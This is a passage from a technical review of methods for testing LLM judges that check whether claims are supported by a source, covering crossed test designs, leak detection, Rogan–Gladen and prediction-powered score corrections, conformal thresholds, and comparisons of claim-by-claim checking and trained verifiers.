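$$\text{effect of support} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(u_p - s_p) + (u_c - s_c)\big]$$

$$\text{effect of wording} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(u_p - u_c) + (s_p - s_c)\big]$$

A large effect of support means that the judge distinguishes supported from unsupported claims. A positive effect of wording means that it flags confident claims less often. Here are three invented judges:

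| Judge | $u_p$ | $u_c$ | $s_p$ | $s_c$ | Effect of support | Effect of wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swayed by confidence | 80% | 50% | 20% | 5% | 52.5 points | 22.5 points |
| Hardly checks the source | 30% | 30% | 25% | 25% | 5 points | 0 |
| Checks, but is lenient | 50% | 50% | 2% | 2% | 48 points | 0 |

If the test included only confidently worded errors, the judge swayed by confidence and the lenient judge would look the same, since both catch 50% of them. Rewriting claims in a neutral tone before judging might help the judge swayed by confidence, but it would not help the lenient one.

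A test can vary polish and length in the same way, but it must do so for both supported and unsupported claims. Li and colleagues polished both answers in each pair but lengthened only the faulty one, so their test cannot distinguish a judge that ignores length from one that penalizes it.

### Crediting only the right reason

A judge can flag an unsupported claim for a reason unrelated to the error. A test can detect this if it requires the judge to choose a reason from a fixed list and quote the relevant words of the source. For the claim "The treatment lasted 48 days", the correct reason is a wrong number and the correct quotation is "12 weeks". A judge that flags the claim because the source omits the dose should get no credit.

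Shah and colleagues counted an error as caught only if the judge gave the right reason for objecting. This barely changed the number of errors that GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 caught when they had both documents. It mattered much more when a judge had little evidence. In a pilot, Gemini objected to all 24 faulty answers when given only the citation, but it gave the right reason for only 11.

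The rule also affects the count of false alarms. With both documents, Gemini objected to 22 of 48 answers that cited the current standard, but never because it judged the standard out of date. The researchers suspect that the wording of the questions provoked these objections. A product that blocks an answer after any objection would still wrongly block all 22, so a test should report both counts.

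A person or a model has to mark free-text reasons. Li and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which agreed with a human annotator on 91.7% of 120 explanations. Its only errors were rejecting about 13% of the explanations that the annotator accepted, mostly ones about missing qualifications. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, recommends human checks of automated marking, especially when judges differ in their command of a language. Its annotators could not interpret 7.7% of the judges' explanations and noted ungrammatical Norwegian and Urdu.

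An item should count as correct only when the judge gets both the verdict and the reason right. In one of Li and colleagues' hard sets, GPT-4o mini gave a sound reason for 75% of its correct verdicts, but it got so few verdicts right that it had both right on only about 20% of items. A simple program can check whether quoted words appear in the source, which would have exposed the invented quotations in Verma's legal test.

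### Removing the source and looking for leaks

If the judge is run again on the same claims without the source, it should be unable to tell errors from controls, so its balanced accuracy should be close to 0.5. A higher score means that the judge can tell some errors from controls by the text of the claims alone.

One correct guess could be luck. If three judges guess at random on both claims in a pair, all three will get both right in one pair out of 64 on average. A test with 200 pairs would contain about three such pairs by chance. If there are 30, the author should look for what the claims in those pairs have in common and rewrite them.

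Items should not be chosen by how well the judges perform *with* the source. Li and colleagues made their first hard set from their judges' mistakes, which tied it to those judges' weaknesses, so they had to build a second.

A test leaks when something other than the property under test predicts its labels. Chen and colleagues looked for leaks in five public datasets used to evaluate judges and reward models. They trained simple classifiers on surface features such as length, punctuation, the number of hedges and short character sequences. They kept related items together when splitting the data so that a classifier could not succeed by recognising a document.

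Four of the five datasets consist of pairs of answers, one labelled better. Chance is 50% for each.

| Dataset | Labels reproduced from surface form alone |
|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 54.7% |
| RewardBench | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 67.4% |

A judge that agrees with 67% of MT-Bench's votes may therefore be responding only to the form of the answers. On the fifth dataset, HelpSteer2, which rates single answers, surface form predicted the ratings only slightly better than chance. These datasets test general quality, so the figures may not carry over to tests of grounding, but the same mistake is easy to make there. On a dataset related to the researchers' earlier work, where the label depended on how each answer was generated, the classifiers were right 99.6% of the time.

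RewardBench's designers tried to stop judges from succeeding by picking the longer answer, but according to Chen and colleagues this reversed the clue, and picking the shorter answer is right in 59.7% of pairs. Such clues are weakest in RM-Bench, which gives every pair three levels of style, much like the crossed design for confidence. MT-Bench is harder to interpret because people may prefer answers with a certain form, in which case the classifier has detected part of what the votes measure.

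Chen and colleagues propose reporting how much room a dataset leaves for real judgment:

$$\text{validation power} = a_{\text{human}} - a_{\text{surface}}$$

Here $a_{\text{human}}$ is how well people can reproduce the labels and $a_{\text{surface}}$ is how well the best surface classifier can, both corrected for chance. When their difference is near zero, even high agreement between a judge and the labels is uninformative.

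In the migraine test's removed-hedge pair, the unsupported claim says "reduces" and the control says "possibly reduces", so a judge could get both right without reading the source, by flagging every claim that lacks a hedge. The best fix is to keep the claim and change the source. "Magnesium reduces headaches in adults with frequent migraine" is unsupported by the original passage, but supported if the last sentence of [1] is rewritten without "may". The claim is identical in both items, so a classifier that reads only the claim cannot beat 50%. The control for the fact about women and men already works this way. After changing a source, the test's author has to check that it does not contradict itself.

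### Whether planted errors resemble natural ones

Belikova and Rykov sort benchmarks by where their errors come from. Natural errors are mistakes that models made in ordinary use, and synthetic errors are mistakes that somebody inserted. Semi-natural errors are mistakes that a model makes by itself after researchers set up conditions that encourage them. In PsiloQA, for example, models answer questions without the text they need. Belikova and Rykov warn that success on synthetic errors may not carry over to natural ones.

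The objection is strongest in machine translation. *Fact over Fiction* (2026) cites an argument by Guerreiro and colleagues that synthetic errors differ fundamentally from real translation hallucinations, which include output detached from the original sentence, unlike a planted wrong number. In answers about a document, planted overstatements and invented details are probably closer to real errors, since both occur in real answers, but it is unclear how close. Li and colleagues note that they could not check their results for overstatements and omissions on natural errors, because no natural dataset labels pairs of answers by whether they differ in one of these ways.

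A developer can get more realistic errors by asking the deployed model how long the treatment lasted without showing it the passage. Any wrong answer will be in the model's own style and one it would rate as plausible. People then have to check each answer against the passage, so the labels cost more, and the mix of errors will overrepresent cases where the model lacked information. It makes sense to use planted errors to measure which types of error a judge misses, and a smaller sample of real answers to find out which types occur in practice. If two judges rank in a different order on the planted errors than on the real ones, the planted set is missing something important.

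### Refreshing a test that judges may have seen

Once a test is public, its items can end up in a model's training data, and a later judge may recall the errors from training rather than detect them. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* counters this by generating new samples for each evaluation. Shah and colleagues' method can also supply new items, because it can turn any table of replacements into questions, answers and controls, and publishers keep adding replacements.

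New items may differ in difficulty from the old ones, as the 40-point gap between two generating models shows. Running at least one unchanged judge on both the old and new versions each time the test changes helps distinguish a change in difficulty from a change in the judges. Private items, made from recent documents by the same procedure, can help show whether a new judge has been exposed to the public items. If the new judge scores much higher on the public items than on the private ones, while the unchanged judge scores equally well on both, the new judge has probably been exposed to the public items.

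Changing the source also helps detect a judge that has memorised labels. If the passage gives 12 weeks in one version and 10 in another, only the first supports "The treatment lasted 84 days", so a judge that repeats the old label will get the second wrong.

### What two tools automate

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source library from the RAND Corporation that generates and runs tests for a judge. MAWILE does something similar through a web interface, where a planning model proposes edits and the user accepts, changes or adds to them.

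| Part of the work | Judge Reliability Harness | MAWILE |
|---|---|---|
| Writing errors | Rewrites an answer so that its label should reverse | Seven kinds, including an inserted unsupported claim and an unnecessary refusal |
| Writing harmless edits | Layout, paraphrase and length | Sixteen kinds, including tone, length, confidence and rewording of the judge's own instructions |
| Checking the edits | A validating model, then optional human review | A validating model, with examples open to inspection |
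| Measuring random variation | Repeats identical items | Repeats identical items |
| Scoring | By verdict | By verdict |

With both tools, the developer chooses the sources and claims. Neither tool pairs each type of error with a supported control of the same type, scores judges on whether they gave the right reason, or has a built-in way to run the judge without the source. A developer could add some of these features to MAWILE as custom edits. MAWILE's default list also treats a change in expressed confidence as harmless, which is wrong for a grounding judge whenever the source is hedged.

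The amount of human review that generated items need depends on the material. Dev and colleagues accepted all the generated edits to short answers and essays unchanged. For transcripts of AI agents at work, people had to rewrite parts of 14 of the 16 that the tool had made worse, mainly because the editing model's safety training interfered. Reviewers see the intended label when they accept, edit or reject an item, so their review does not replace blind labelling. The trial was small, with ten items from each of three benchmarks, so a single item could change a rate by ten percentage points.

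MAWILE does not need labelled data, because it only checks whether a judge's verdict changes as expected after an edit. Hassell and colleagues warn that it therefore measures the judge's sensitivity to edits, not whether its verdicts are correct. A sensitivity test can still find failures that ordinary accuracy misses. On school mathematics problems, DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged about 98% of the original answers correctly but detected only 49% to 68% of the damaged ones, depending on which model made the edits. Some of those edits may have left the mathematics correct, and a person would have to read the items to tell how many.

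## Using test results to correct scores and bound missed errors

A developer who has tested a judge can use its error rates to correct the share of claims it reports as supported, or to set a cut-off that limits how many unsupported claims get through. Both uses require separate catch and false-alarm rates. Overall accuracy isn't enough, because a lenient judge can still score well on it when unsupported claims are rare.

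### How accuracy hides leniency

The study by Jain and colleagues is the clearest example, although its models judged feedback on code, with no source involved. Fourteen models wrote feedback on student programs and then judged all of it, and people labelled the feedback from six of them. Because only about 7.5% of the labelled feedback was invalid, a judge at the typical limits, which passes 96% of valid feedback and catches 25% of invalid feedback, would still be right about 91% of the time.

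Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback and passed 83.8% of the valid feedback. Its balanced accuracy was about 0.69, compared with 0.61 for the judge at the limits, but its plain accuracy was lower, at about 82%. Choosing between the two by plain accuracy would therefore favor the judge at the limits, which misses three-quarters of the errors.

Newer judges can be far more accurate and still differ in leniency. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) gave ten recent models 600 difficult questions, with an answer to mark and the correct answer for each. Average accuracy was 96.5%. They define leniency as the share of a judge's errors that pass a wrong answer, which equals $P_+$ in the coin-flip model only when right and wrong answers are equally common. Leniency differed by up to 56 percentage points between models, and more detailed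 prompts lowered it by 29 points. A judge with 96.5% accuracy makes only about 21 errors on 600 items, so the leniency figures are rough. The accuracy figure is also somewhat circular, because the researchers treated the judges' near-unanimous verdict as correct for 553 of the items.

*OSReward* (2026) tests judges that decide whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. It plots each judge's two rates instead of its accuracy. Most of the judges were lenient, and two-thirds of all errors were unfinished tasks that a judge accepted. GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku leaned strict.

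### Two corrections for a panel of judges

Lenient judges give misleading estimates of how good a model is. In the study of code feedback, people found 92.8% of Qwen Coder Plus's feedback valid, while the 14 judges' estimates ranged from 75.2% to 97.6%. Most estimates in the study were too high, though the largest error, 17.6 points, was an underestimate.

Jain and colleagues first tried voting. A simple majority of the 14 judges caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Their "minority veto", which marks an item invalid if at least four judges object, caught 30.9% and passed 95.5% of the valid feedback. Its estimates of each model's share of valid feedback were off by at most 2.8 points, compared with 4.8 for the majority vote. The researchers repaired badly formatted verdicts before calculating these figures. Without the repairs, the majority vote was off by up to 14.8 points, while the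 veto's error hardly changed.

The veto's estimates were close even though it missed 69% of the invalid feedback, because its misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out. If 92.5% of the feedback were valid, its estimate would be about 93.5%. The veto is much better for estimating a model's overall quality than for finding individual errors. More than a quarter of the invalid items drew no objection from any of the 14 judges, so no rule for counting objections could have caught them.

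Their other method estimates the judges' error rates and the models' quality together. Let $g_i$ be the share of model $i$'s feedback that is valid, $v_j^+$ the share of valid feedback that judge $j$ passes, and $v_j^-$ its catch rate. The share of model $i$'s feedback that judge $j$ passes should then be

$$P_{ij} = g_i v_j^+ + (1-g_i)(1-v_j^-)$$

Testing 14 models with 14 judges gives 196 observed shares and 42 unknowns. The shares alone can't determine the unknowns, because a high pass rate could mean good feedback or lenient judges. The worst error was 15.8 points without human labels, while the average error on the sixth model was 1.2 points when the other five of the six models had labels.

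The researchers describe this as a twofold improvement on the veto, but the comparison favors the regression. The veto's 2.8 points is the worst of six errors, whereas the regression's 1.2 points is an average over tests that each had one model left to predict. The regression also needs people to label all of a model's feedback before that model can serve as a reference, and it assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every model it judges.

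### Correcting the share that one judge reports

The same equation works for a single judge that checks claims against a source. Let $\theta$ be the true share of supported claims, $q_1$ the share of supported claims that the judge passes (one minus the false-alarm rate), and $q_0$ its catch rate. The claims it passes are the supported ones it recognises plus the unsupported ones it misses:

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

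Solving for $\theta$ gives the correction:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Since 1978, epidemiologists have used this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language-model judges.

Suppose that 80% of a system's claims are supported, and that the judge passes 95% of supported claims and catches 60% of unsupported ones. It then reports $0.80 \times 0.95 + 0.20 \times 0.40 = 0.84$. A developer who knows only the 84% and the judge's two rates can recover the true share:

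$$\frac{0.84 + 0.60 - 1}{0.60 + 0.95 - 1} = \frac{0.44}{0.55} = 0.80$$

The denominator is $P_c$ from the coin-flip model, the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate. Rewriting the equation for $p$ in the terms of that model shows which way the raw score errs:

$$p = P_c\,\theta + (1-P_c)\,P_+$$

The raw score is a weighted average of the true share and the judge's $P_+$, so it is too high when the true share is below $P_+$ and too low when it is above. Lee, Zeng and colleagues derive this threshold. In the example, $P_+$ is $0.40/0.45$, or about 0.89, so even this lenient judge underrates the system with 95% support, scoring it at 92%, while it overrates the one with 80%. The 15-point gap between the two systems shrinks to about 8 points in the raw scores.

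If the same judge reported 97%, the formula would give a true share of about 104%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues cap such values at 100%. A small excess can be due to chance, but a large one suggests the judge's measured rates do not apply to the claims it is now checking.

Scores from a more accurate judge need less correction. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), a judge that checked answers for required elements marked 10.4% of absent elements as present and only 0.1% of present elements as absent. At those rates, if 80% of the elements were present, the judge would report 82%. Five of the 130 question-specific checklist lines accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors, so rewriting those lines might help more than correcting the total.

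### How many labelled claims a test needs

The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of $q_0$ and $q_1$. If a judge catches 70 of 100 unsupported claims, its true catch rate could be from 60% to 78%. The table gives the 95% interval for other test sizes when the judge catches 70%.

| Unsupported claims in the test | Plausible catch rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 48–85% |
| 50 | 56–81% |
| 100 | 60–78% |
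| 400 | 65–74% |
| 1,000 | 67–73% |

Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many claims, and only unsupported claims count toward that number. Collecting them from real text can be slow. For *HalluPeer* (2026), two experts checked 1,161 real peer reviews against the submitted papers and found 20 hallucinations. At that rate, they would have to read about 5,800 reviews to find 100.

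The uncertainty in both rates carries over into the corrected share. If the developer runs the judge on $n$ claims and has tested it on $m_0$ unsupported and $m_1$ supported ones, the variance is approximately

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

In the running example, with 1,000 judged claims and 100 test claims of each kind, the corrected share is 80%, with an interval of about 72% to 88%. Judging a million claims instead would narrow the interval only to 73% to 87%, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the test. With the original 1,000 claims, an interval that ignored the judge's errors would run from 82% to 86%, which is narrower but excludes the true value.

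Dividing by $P_c$ multiplies any error in the numerator by $1/P_c$, which is larger for weaker judges. This factor is 1.8 in the example but nearly 5 for a judge at the limits that Jain and colleagues reported. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) adds that a correction based on a small labelled set has every weakness of the interval method it uses. Lee, Zeng and colleagues reduce this problem by adding a few imaginary successes and failures to each count. In their simulations, their intervals contained the true share close to 95% of the time, while intervals around the raw score almost never did.

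They also show how to divide the test labels between supported and unsupported claims. In the example, their rule would put about 130 of the 200 labels on supported claims, even though the judge is much worse at unsupported ones. Supported claims make up most of the output, so a small error in $q_1$ affects more claims. The rule reduces the margin of error only slightly here, from 7.1 points to 6.9.

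Mistakes by the human labellers also distort the correction. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) notes that the estimated rates then measure how often the judge agrees with the labeller, not how often it is correct. A developer can adjust for this if the labellers' own error rates are known and their mistakes are unrelated to the judge's. The mistakes may well be related when a claim goes slightly beyond the source, since a person and a model can easily both overlook that the claim has dropped the source's "may".

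### Labelling a random sample instead

A developer can also have people label a random sample of the claims that the judge is checking in use. If the judge passes 84% of the sample and people pass 80%, its scores are 4 points too high on average, and subtracting 4 points from its score on the remaining claims corrects them. This is prediction-powered inference. A tuned version, PPI++, makes a smaller adjustment when the judge is less informative:

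$$\hat\theta = \bar{Y}_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\,(\hat{p}_{\text{rest}} - \hat{p}_{\text{labelled}})$$

Here $\bar{Y}$ is the share that people passed, $\hat p$ is the share that the judge passed, and $\lambda$ is the judge's weight. In the plain version, $\lambda = 1$.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that both versions give narrower intervals than the Rogan–Gladen formula in large samples. Their variance formulas give the following results for the running example, with 200 randomly chosen claims labelled and 1,000 more scored only by the judge.

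| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 80% ± 8.5 points |
| Human labels alone, ignoring the judge | 80% ± 5.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 80% ± 5.3 points |
| PPI++ | 80% ± 4.6 points |

The Rogan–Gladen correction does worse here than using human labels alone. Lee, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their method does better only when the judge is good enough. A judge that correctly classifies 90% of supported claims and 90% of unsupported ones would help only if between 17% and 83% of the claims were supported, and in many systems more than 83% are. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of answers, met the condition, though GPT-4.1 mini met it on an easier benchmark.

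An important advantage of the Rogan–Gladen formula is that the test need not contain the same share of supported claims as real use. If half the claims in a planted test are supported, the example judge would pass 67.5% of them, an excess of 17.5 points. Subtracting that excess from the judge's 84% pass rate gives 66.5%, which is far too low, while the Rogan–Gladen formula still gives 80%. A planted test therefore works for the formula but not for prediction-powered inference, which needs new random labels whenever the system changes.

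### Comparing two systems

A correction can make a comparison worse if the judge's error rates differ between the systems. Suppose that 80% of each system's claims are supported and that the judge accepts 95% of those. It catches 60% of the first system's unsupported claims but only 40% of the second's, because the second's are more plausible. The raw scores are then 84% and 88%. If the developer corrects both with the first system's rates, the scores become 80% and 87%, which widens the second system's false lead from 4 points to 7.

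Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more extreme case with biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw scores from the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones ($P_c = 0.09$) and did somewhat better with Qwen's ($P_c = 0.38$). Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

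Measuring the judge's rates separately for each model removed the confident error, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true lead. On mathematics questions, where the models were practically tied and the judge's rates for the two did not clearly differ, the shared correction still produced a false gap of 8.9 points.

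Adding test items makes a biased comparison more precise but not less biased, as *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) points out. It helps to label some outputs from both systems and check whether the judge's rates match. Fiedler recommends reporting $P_c$ for each system and the difference between them, all with intervals. An interval for the difference that includes zero does not prove that the same rates can safely be used for both systems.

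### Setting a threshold that limits missed errors

Correcting the total does not identify which claims are unsupported. For that, Goo and colleagues use conformal prediction, a method that turns a judge's scores into a flagging rule with a chosen catch rate. The judge has to score each claim for how likely it is to be supported. The threshold then comes from claims known to be unsupported:

1. Choose a tolerance $\alpha$, the share of unsupported claims that may get through. Take 10%.
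2. Collect $n$ unsupported claims with human labels. Take 99.
3. Have the judge score them, and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
4. Calculate $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here $k = 100 \times 0.9 = 90$.
5. Use the 90th-lowest score as the threshold, and flag every new claim that scores at or below it.

If a new unsupported claim comes from the same population as the 99, only chance determines the order of the 100 scores, so the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The rule catches the claim if its score is among the lowest 90, which has a 90% probability. Ties can only raise the catch rate, because the rule also flags claims that score exactly at the threshold.

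Using $n+1$ instead of $n$ matters when there are few labels. With 25 labeled unsupported claims and a 90% target, Goo and colleagues' rule caught 92%, while an ordinary 90th-percentile threshold caught 85%. With 200 claims, the two performed almost the same. With fewer than nine claims, $k$ is larger than $n$, and the only way to guarantee 90% is to flag everything.

The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 claims, an unlucky set could give a threshold that catches only about 83% of errors in the long run, and a lucky one about 95%. The 90% is also an average over kinds of error. If nine in ten calibration claims cite an unrelated paper and the rest omit a "may" that is in the source, a rule that catches every unrelated citation but no omitted "may" still meets the target.

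The method does not limit false alarms, so a poor judge can reach any catch rate by flagging most of what it checks. At the 90% setting, Goo and colleagues' judge, the small attribution checker AttrScore, flagged fairly few citations, about 3% of those written by the literature-review system OpenScholar and 6% of those written by another, PaperQA2.

The full guard tries to repair a citation before flagging it. A keyword search picks another of the retrieved passages, and the checker tests the claim against it. If the claim passes, the guard moves the citation there. On labelled data, the keyword search ranked the right passage first 69% of the time. In real answers, however, most of the flagged claims that were truly unsupported had no supporting passage to move the citation to. The repair step also gives the checker a second chance to accept an unsupported claim. The proof covers only the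 threshold, so the guard as a whole could miss more than the chosen 10%.

### When the planted errors are too easy

These methods assume that the unsupported claims in the test resemble those in use. Goo and colleagues calibrated the guard on claims paired with unrelated passages from the same scientific paper. The checker gave these mismatched pairs an average support score of 0.20. They then tested the guard on 71 SciFact claims that people had labelled unsupported by on-topic evidence. These averaged 0.50, and the threshold that caught 90% of the mismatched pairs caught only 37% of them. A threshold set to catch 98% of the mismatched pairs caught 61%.

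Recalibrating on the harder claims restored the 90% catch rate, but the guard then flagged about 46% of the citations in real answers. Goo and colleagues regard the SciFact claims as close to the hardest case, so a real system would probably fall in between. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) also found that such guarantees do not hold when the calibration claims come from a different model than the claims being checked.

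In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) shows that a detector can meet its guaranteed catch rate and still be useless. His detector, which mostly measured similarity in meaning between an answer and its source, caught about 95% of errors on every dataset, as intended. It raised no false alarms when the errors were answers swapped in from other questions. When the errors were written by models, it wrongly flagged 50% of the sound text in one dataset, 88% in another, and all of it in a third. GPT-4o mini, used as a judge on the third dataset, caught 67% of the errors with a 7% false-alarm rate. No threshold could have made the original detector useful there, so the better remedy was a different detector.

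Easy errors also spoil the correction formula. Suppose that a planted test puts the example judge's catch rate at 90% when it is really 60%. The formula then turns the raw score of 84% into

$$\frac{0.84 + 0.90 - 1}{0.90 + 0.95 - 1} \approx 0.87$$

The true share is 80%, so the corrected score is further off than the raw one. A partial fix is to measure the catch rate for each type of error, then weight the types by how often they occur in a sample of real answers. This helps when the test has too many unrelated citations and too few dropped hedges, but not when the hedges dropped for the test are easier to spot than those dropped in real answers.

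For the guard, Goo and colleagues advise labelling at least 200 flagged citations from the system in use and recalibrating on the unsupported ones. That sample leaves out every unsupported claim that scored too high to be flagged, and those are the hard cases that the new threshold is supposed to catch. A sounder sample would also include claims that the judge passed, but it would require more labelling. If 5% of a system's citations are unsupported, finding 100 of them by random sampling means labelling about 2,000. Oversampling low scores would reduce that number, but the developer would then need to weight the claims to match how often each score occurs in use.

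## Comparisons of judge designs: claim-by-claim checks, trained verifiers, annotated examples and panels

Besides correcting scores and moving thresholds, which leave the judge unchanged, developers have tried to build better judges. They split answers into claims and check each one, train small models to do the judging, show the judge examples that people have labelled, make it answer the question before grading, or let several judges vote.

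### Checking one claim at a time

A judge that reads a whole answer can overlook one invented detail among many sound ones. In claim-by-claim checking, a model first splits the answer into short claims. A judge then checks each claim against the source, and a program combines the verdicts. RAGAS, the scoring tool that proved too strict for Mohammadi and for Goo and colleagues, works this way. Its faithfulness score, which Kamelhar (2026) describes in *GSAR*, is a simple fraction:

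$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{claims in the answer that the source supports}}{\text{all claims in the answer}}$$

Suppose an answer about the migraine trial makes five claims. The passage supports four, and the fifth gives a dose of 400 mg, which the passage never mentions. The answer scores 4/5, or 0.8. If the writer adds five more claims copied from the passage, the invented dose is still there but the score rises to 0.9.

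A developer who accepts any answer scoring 0.8 would therefore accept the answer with the invented dose. GSAR, Kamelhar's scoring system, uses the same threshold for releasing a report unchanged. It weights claims by the kind of evidence behind them, but if the weights are equal, a report with one unsupported claim in five still scores 0.8. A contradicted claim lowers the score even less, because Kamelhar's demonstration gives it half weight in the denominator. Four supported claims and one contradicted claim therefore score 4/4.5, or 0.89.

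The alternative is to fail an answer if any claim fails, as FACTS Grounding does, but then answers with more claims are more likely to be failed wrongly. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of supported claims, independently, it will fail 23% of fully supported answers with five claims and 64% of those with twenty. Mittal and Arike saw a similar effect with mathematical solutions. Their judge, o4-mini, wrongly flagged 10.4% of correct steps when it judged one step at a time, but reported an error in 40.4% of flawless solutions when it searched each solution as a whole. It is safer to act on the individual flags and use the fraction of supported claims to compare systems.

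*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* compares the two approaches on four sets of labelled summaries. The table gives average balanced accuracy. The first three judges are small models trained for checking, and the others are general language models. For the general models, the last column shows the better result from two prompts.

| Judge | Claim by claim | Whole summary |
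|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open (110 million parameters) | 67.1% | 65.8% |
| MiniCheck (355 million) | 68.8% | 62.5% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck (7 billion) | 71.2% | 73.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.8% | 58.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.3% | 74.4% |
| GPT-4o | 73.0% | 77.4% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 72.1% | 76.2% |

Splitting the text into single claims helped the smaller judges in the table and slightly hurt the larger ones. The language models got a different prompt for each approach (the RAGAS prompt for single claims), so some of the difference between their results on the two approaches may come from the prompt.

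Splitting a sentence into claims can introduce errors. Take the sentence "The magnesium group had fewer headache days because nine people left the trial." A model might split it into "The magnesium group had fewer headache days" and "Nine people left the trial." The passage supports both claims, but neither includes the invented cause.

Prompts that split answers into claims also leave some things out on purpose. *RankJudge* prompts the model to aim for one to five claims per turn and to ignore hedges. If the model drops the "may" from "Magnesium may reduce headaches", a supported claim becomes unsupported. The model is also meant to skip claims that something is absent unless the source directly contradicts them, so the judge might never receive an answer's claim that nobody in the trial had taken magnesium before.

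Such choices can change how much of an answer the score covers. Zhang and colleagues filtered out sentences that made no complete clinical claim of their own. The filter kept 658 of the 674 sentences that Claude Opus 5 wrote, but only 345 of Claude Haiku 4.5's 792, because Haiku often pasted in quotes and wrote little in its own words.

### A prompt that rules out outside knowledge

Splitting a response into claims does not stop a judge from using its memory. *HalluScan* (2026) prompts its judge to assess each claim against the context "and general knowledge", although the score is meant to count claims that the context supports. A judge following that prompt could pass the Liverpool claim.

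The claim-support prompt that Zhang and colleagues wrote for *Verifiable by Construction* instructs the judge: "Use no outside or world knowledge, and treat no other text as evidence." When two verdicts tie, it tells the judge to "choose the one that gives the claim less credit", but only "for a true toss-up, not as a general bias."

A single contradicted point makes the whole verdict "contradicted". In one case, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should be told about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from 12 weeks' gestation. The source passage it quoted gave the dose but not when to start. The judge marked the claim only partially supported, although a model could easily supply the timing from its training.

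Two of the researchers checked the judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, on 70 claims without seeing its verdicts. It had called 30 of these fully supported, 30 partially supported, and 10 unsupported or contradicted. One researcher agreed with the judge on 91% of the claims (kappa 0.86) and the other on 89% (kappa 0.81). The researchers agreed with each other on 91% (kappa 0.85).

Both annotators upheld all 30 of the "fully supported" verdicts they checked from the judge, but with so small a sample, as many as one in ten such verdicts could still be wrong. In every disagreement, the judge gave the claim less credit than the annotator did, which is the outcome the tie rule favors. One of two alternative judges was even stricter, finding full support for 29.6% of the claims that Opus had backed with a quote, compared with 37.8% for DeepSeek.

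The check covers the whole prompt, so it does not isolate the effect of the ban on outside knowledge. In the swapped-reference test, a similar instruction closed less than a third of GPT-4o's accuracy gap. An instruction can also overcorrect, as when the warnings about an incomplete record brought back false alarms.

### Trained verifiers

A different approach is to train a model to compare a claim with a text. Most such verifiers build on entailment. A text entails a claim if a reader who accepts the text should conclude that the claim is true. Entailment models usually label each pair of text and claim as entailed, contradicted or neutral. The Liverpool claim is neutral, so training on such pairs should teach a model to flag facts that are true but absent from the text.

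*How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) reports that Falke and colleagues first applied entailment models to summaries in 2019 and found that standard entailment data transferred poorly. Later developers used training data closer to the task. MiniCheck, released in 2024, was trained on examples of unsupported claims written by GPT-4. The company Vectara trained HHEM on labelled answers, including those in RAGTruth, and has used it to rank more than 130 language models.

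These verifiers do well for their size. On whole summaries, the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck was within four points of GPT-4o, and HHEM beat several much larger models. But without further help, no verifier or language model exceeded 69% balanced accuracy on FaithBench, a set of summaries chosen because detectors disagreed about them.

Kamelhar compared HHEM with RAGAS, using GPT-5.4 as the RAGAS judge, on 200 claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. HHEM caught every contradicted claim and RAGAS caught 63%, but RAGAS had higher overall accuracy, 88% against 86%, so HHEM must have made more errors on the other claims. HHEM was also trained on FEVER, which makes its perfect catch rate less impressive.

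Verifiers are weakest on text that paraphrases its source. Kumar and colleagues built a checker that uses a small entailment model to link each claim to its evidence. On RAGTruth, it found 92.7% of the errors and a language-model judge found 91.5%, and the checker raised a quarter fewer false alarms. On summaries, which reword their sources heavily, its balanced accuracy was 0.522, barely above chance.

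*SEVA* (2026) gives an example of how training can make a verifier reject accurate paraphrases. The verifier rejected the claim that a policy aimed to reduce emissions when the source described a regulation aimed at lowering greenhouse gas output, because "emissions" is the broader term. Training had rewarded it more for naming a specific error than for declaring a claim supported, so it leaned towards rejection when in doubt. This is the opposite fault to rewarding fluent inventions, and it penalises writers who use their own words. The kind of bias-aware training that Zhou and colleagues tried addresses a separate problem, attraction to style.

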